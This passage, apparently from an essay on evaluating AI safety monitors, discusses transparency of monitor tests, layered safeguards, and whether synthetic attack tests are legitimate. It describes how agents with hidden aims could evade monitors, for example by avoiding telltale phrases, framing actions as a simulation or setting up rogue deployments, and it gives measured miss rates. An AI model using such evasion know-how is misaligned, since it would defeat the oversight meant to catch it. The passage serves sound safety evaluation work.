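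All of these conditions are more likely to hide bad news than good news. If a published review reports a serious weakness, that is strong evidence that the weakness exists, because the company had reasons to want it left out. A review that reports no serious weakness is weaker evidence that there is none, especially when the reviewers had little time or access.

### Why developers withhold details

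AI companies have a commercial reason to withhold details. A Reuters report in The Straits Times says they worry that evaluators working inside them could take proprietary information to rivals. At OpenAI, the two evaluators were accompanied on site and used company devices that never left the premises. OpenAI says their findings helped strengthen its safeguards, so a confidential exercise can improve monitoring even if the public learns little.

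Security is another reason to withhold figures. It is a strong argument against publishing miss rates by attack type, but a much weaker one against publishing what GovAI asks for. An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing that reviewers recognise 70% of the attacks they see. Coverage is the most sensitive of these figures, because a breakdown by type of deployment shows which deployments are not monitored. A developer could publish the total and give the breakdown to outside reviewers in confidence.

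*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, so an auditor has no agreed standard to check a company against. In a mature field, a trusted auditor's certificate can replace the underlying data. But tests of monitors may still turn out to be wrong, as the tests of many published image classifier defences did, and other researchers can discover this only if they know how the developer ran the test.

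### Monitoring as one layer among several

Developers can reasonably reply that a monitor doesn't have to catch every attack by itself. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic lists other safeguards, including protections against theft of the model, isolated environments for training and evaluations, reviews of code changes, and classifiers that block actions. It also argues that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, and very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their conduct everywhere. Anthropic thinks that if such misalignment existed, its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Its argument therefore depends heavily on the models being safe in the first place.

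To see how the layers combine, suppose that a model has a 2% chance of having dangerous hidden aims, a 10% chance of being able to act on them covertly if it has them, and a 50% chance of getting past all the safeguards if it tries. The chance of disaster is

0.02 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.1%

Even if the safeguards never worked, the result would only double to 0.2%, so a developer who believes the first two figures can accept a rather poor monitor.

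However, the 10% has to apply to models with hidden aims. A model that has hidden its aims throughout the developer's tests is probably better than average at acting covertly. If the figure for such a model is 60%, the chance of disaster rises to 0.6%. The same ability would make the model more likely to get past the monitor, so the 50% may also be too low. A developer who estimates each layer from ordinary models and multiplies the results could therefore substantially understate the risk.

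METR's findings from early 2026 support Anthropic's view that its agents weren't yet good at covert attacks. But METR also expected agents to become able to set up much more robust rogue deployments in the following months. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its own assessment that its models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes. As confidence that agents are poor at covert attacks falls, the developer needs better evidence about the monitor.

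### Legitimacy arguments

A developer who uses a test as evidence about a monitor in deployment has to explain why results on synthetic attacks are relevant to real conduct. Griffin and colleagues call this explanation a *legitimacy argument*. They want to estimate the probability that a monitor will fail to flag the transcript containing a deployed agent's first dangerous action. Evaluators usually can't collect such transcripts before deployment, so they use substitutes.

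The substitutes differ from what they stand for in several ways. The agent might not have produced these transcripts under its normal instructions. The test environment is safe and may not resemble the real one. The evaluators chose the harm, and a real agent might do something they didn't think to include. Transcripts from real incidents avoid some of these problems, but they come from an earlier model, and a new one may behave differently.

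These differences can raise or lower the measured miss rate. Griffin and colleagues found that attacking models often repeated the phrase "side task" from their instructions, and that monitors quoted it when explaining why they flagged a transcript. This probably makes the monitors look better than they are. In other transcripts, removing the attack instructions made it look as if the agent had imagined a request from the user. Monitors sometimes treated this as an honest mistake, which raised the miss rate.

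Real conduct can also have features that the synthetic attacks lack. In one incident described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the agent's talk of a simulation misled the offline monitor. Griffin and colleagues know of no published method for generating attacks that had produced exactly this kind of reasoning, and no earlier monitor test had revealed the weakness.

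#### The conservativeness dilemma

Evaluators usually defend a test by arguing that it was *conservative*, meaning that its assumptions, such as a worst-case attacker, should raise the miss rate. If the monitor still does well, they argue that it will do at least as well in deployment, because the pessimistic assumptions make up for any errors in the test.

That doesn't follow if other features of the test lower the miss rate. Suppose that a monitor would miss 10% of real attacks. Letting the red team practise raises the miss rate to 30%, but 80% of its transcripts contain a telltale phrase that the monitor always flags. The measured miss rate is then

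0.20 × 30% = 6%

The evaluators gave the attackers an advantage that real agents wouldn't have, and still underestimated the real miss rate.

In a harsher test, where the red team has months to practise and can edit transcripts freely, the monitor will probably miss many attacks, but the developer can dismiss the result as unrealistic. The objection is sometimes reasonable. In the transcript editing that Griffin and colleagues used, for example, a language model judged whether the edited commands would still have done the harm, but nobody ran them. However, if the developer would have accepted a low miss rate from the same test as proof of safety, it can't fairly ignore a high one.

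Evaluators therefore have to choose between a very conservative test, which tends to produce a high miss rate that is easy to dismiss, and a milder one, which may produce a low miss rate that nobody can show to be conservative. Griffin and colleagues encountered both problems. If they had used only attack instructions from earlier work, they would have found a miss rate of at most 0.5%. Their attempts to raise that rate had limited success for several weeks, and they could have concluded that the monitor was robust. They then found three ways to get much higher miss rates. A developer who thinks the real figure is closer to 0.5% than to 23%, the highest rate measured, has to argue that the basic attacks resemble real conduct more closely than the stronger ones do.

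Even the strongest of these attacks may not be the worst case. In the test, the target agent, Qwen 3.8 27B, was less capable than the monitor's underlying model, GPT-5.4, whereas agents at most leading developers are at least as capable as their monitors. Griffin and colleagues also never used the final monitor's verdicts to improve the attacks, and they expect that doing so could produce stronger ones.

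They regard the choice of attacks as an open problem. Developers could make bad results harder to dismiss by deciding beforehand how they would respond to them. For example, a developer might commit to blocking risky actions until a person approves them if a red team allowed 50 verdicts per attack gets more than 10% of its attacks past the monitor. The developer would then have to make any argument that the test is unrealistic before seeing the result.
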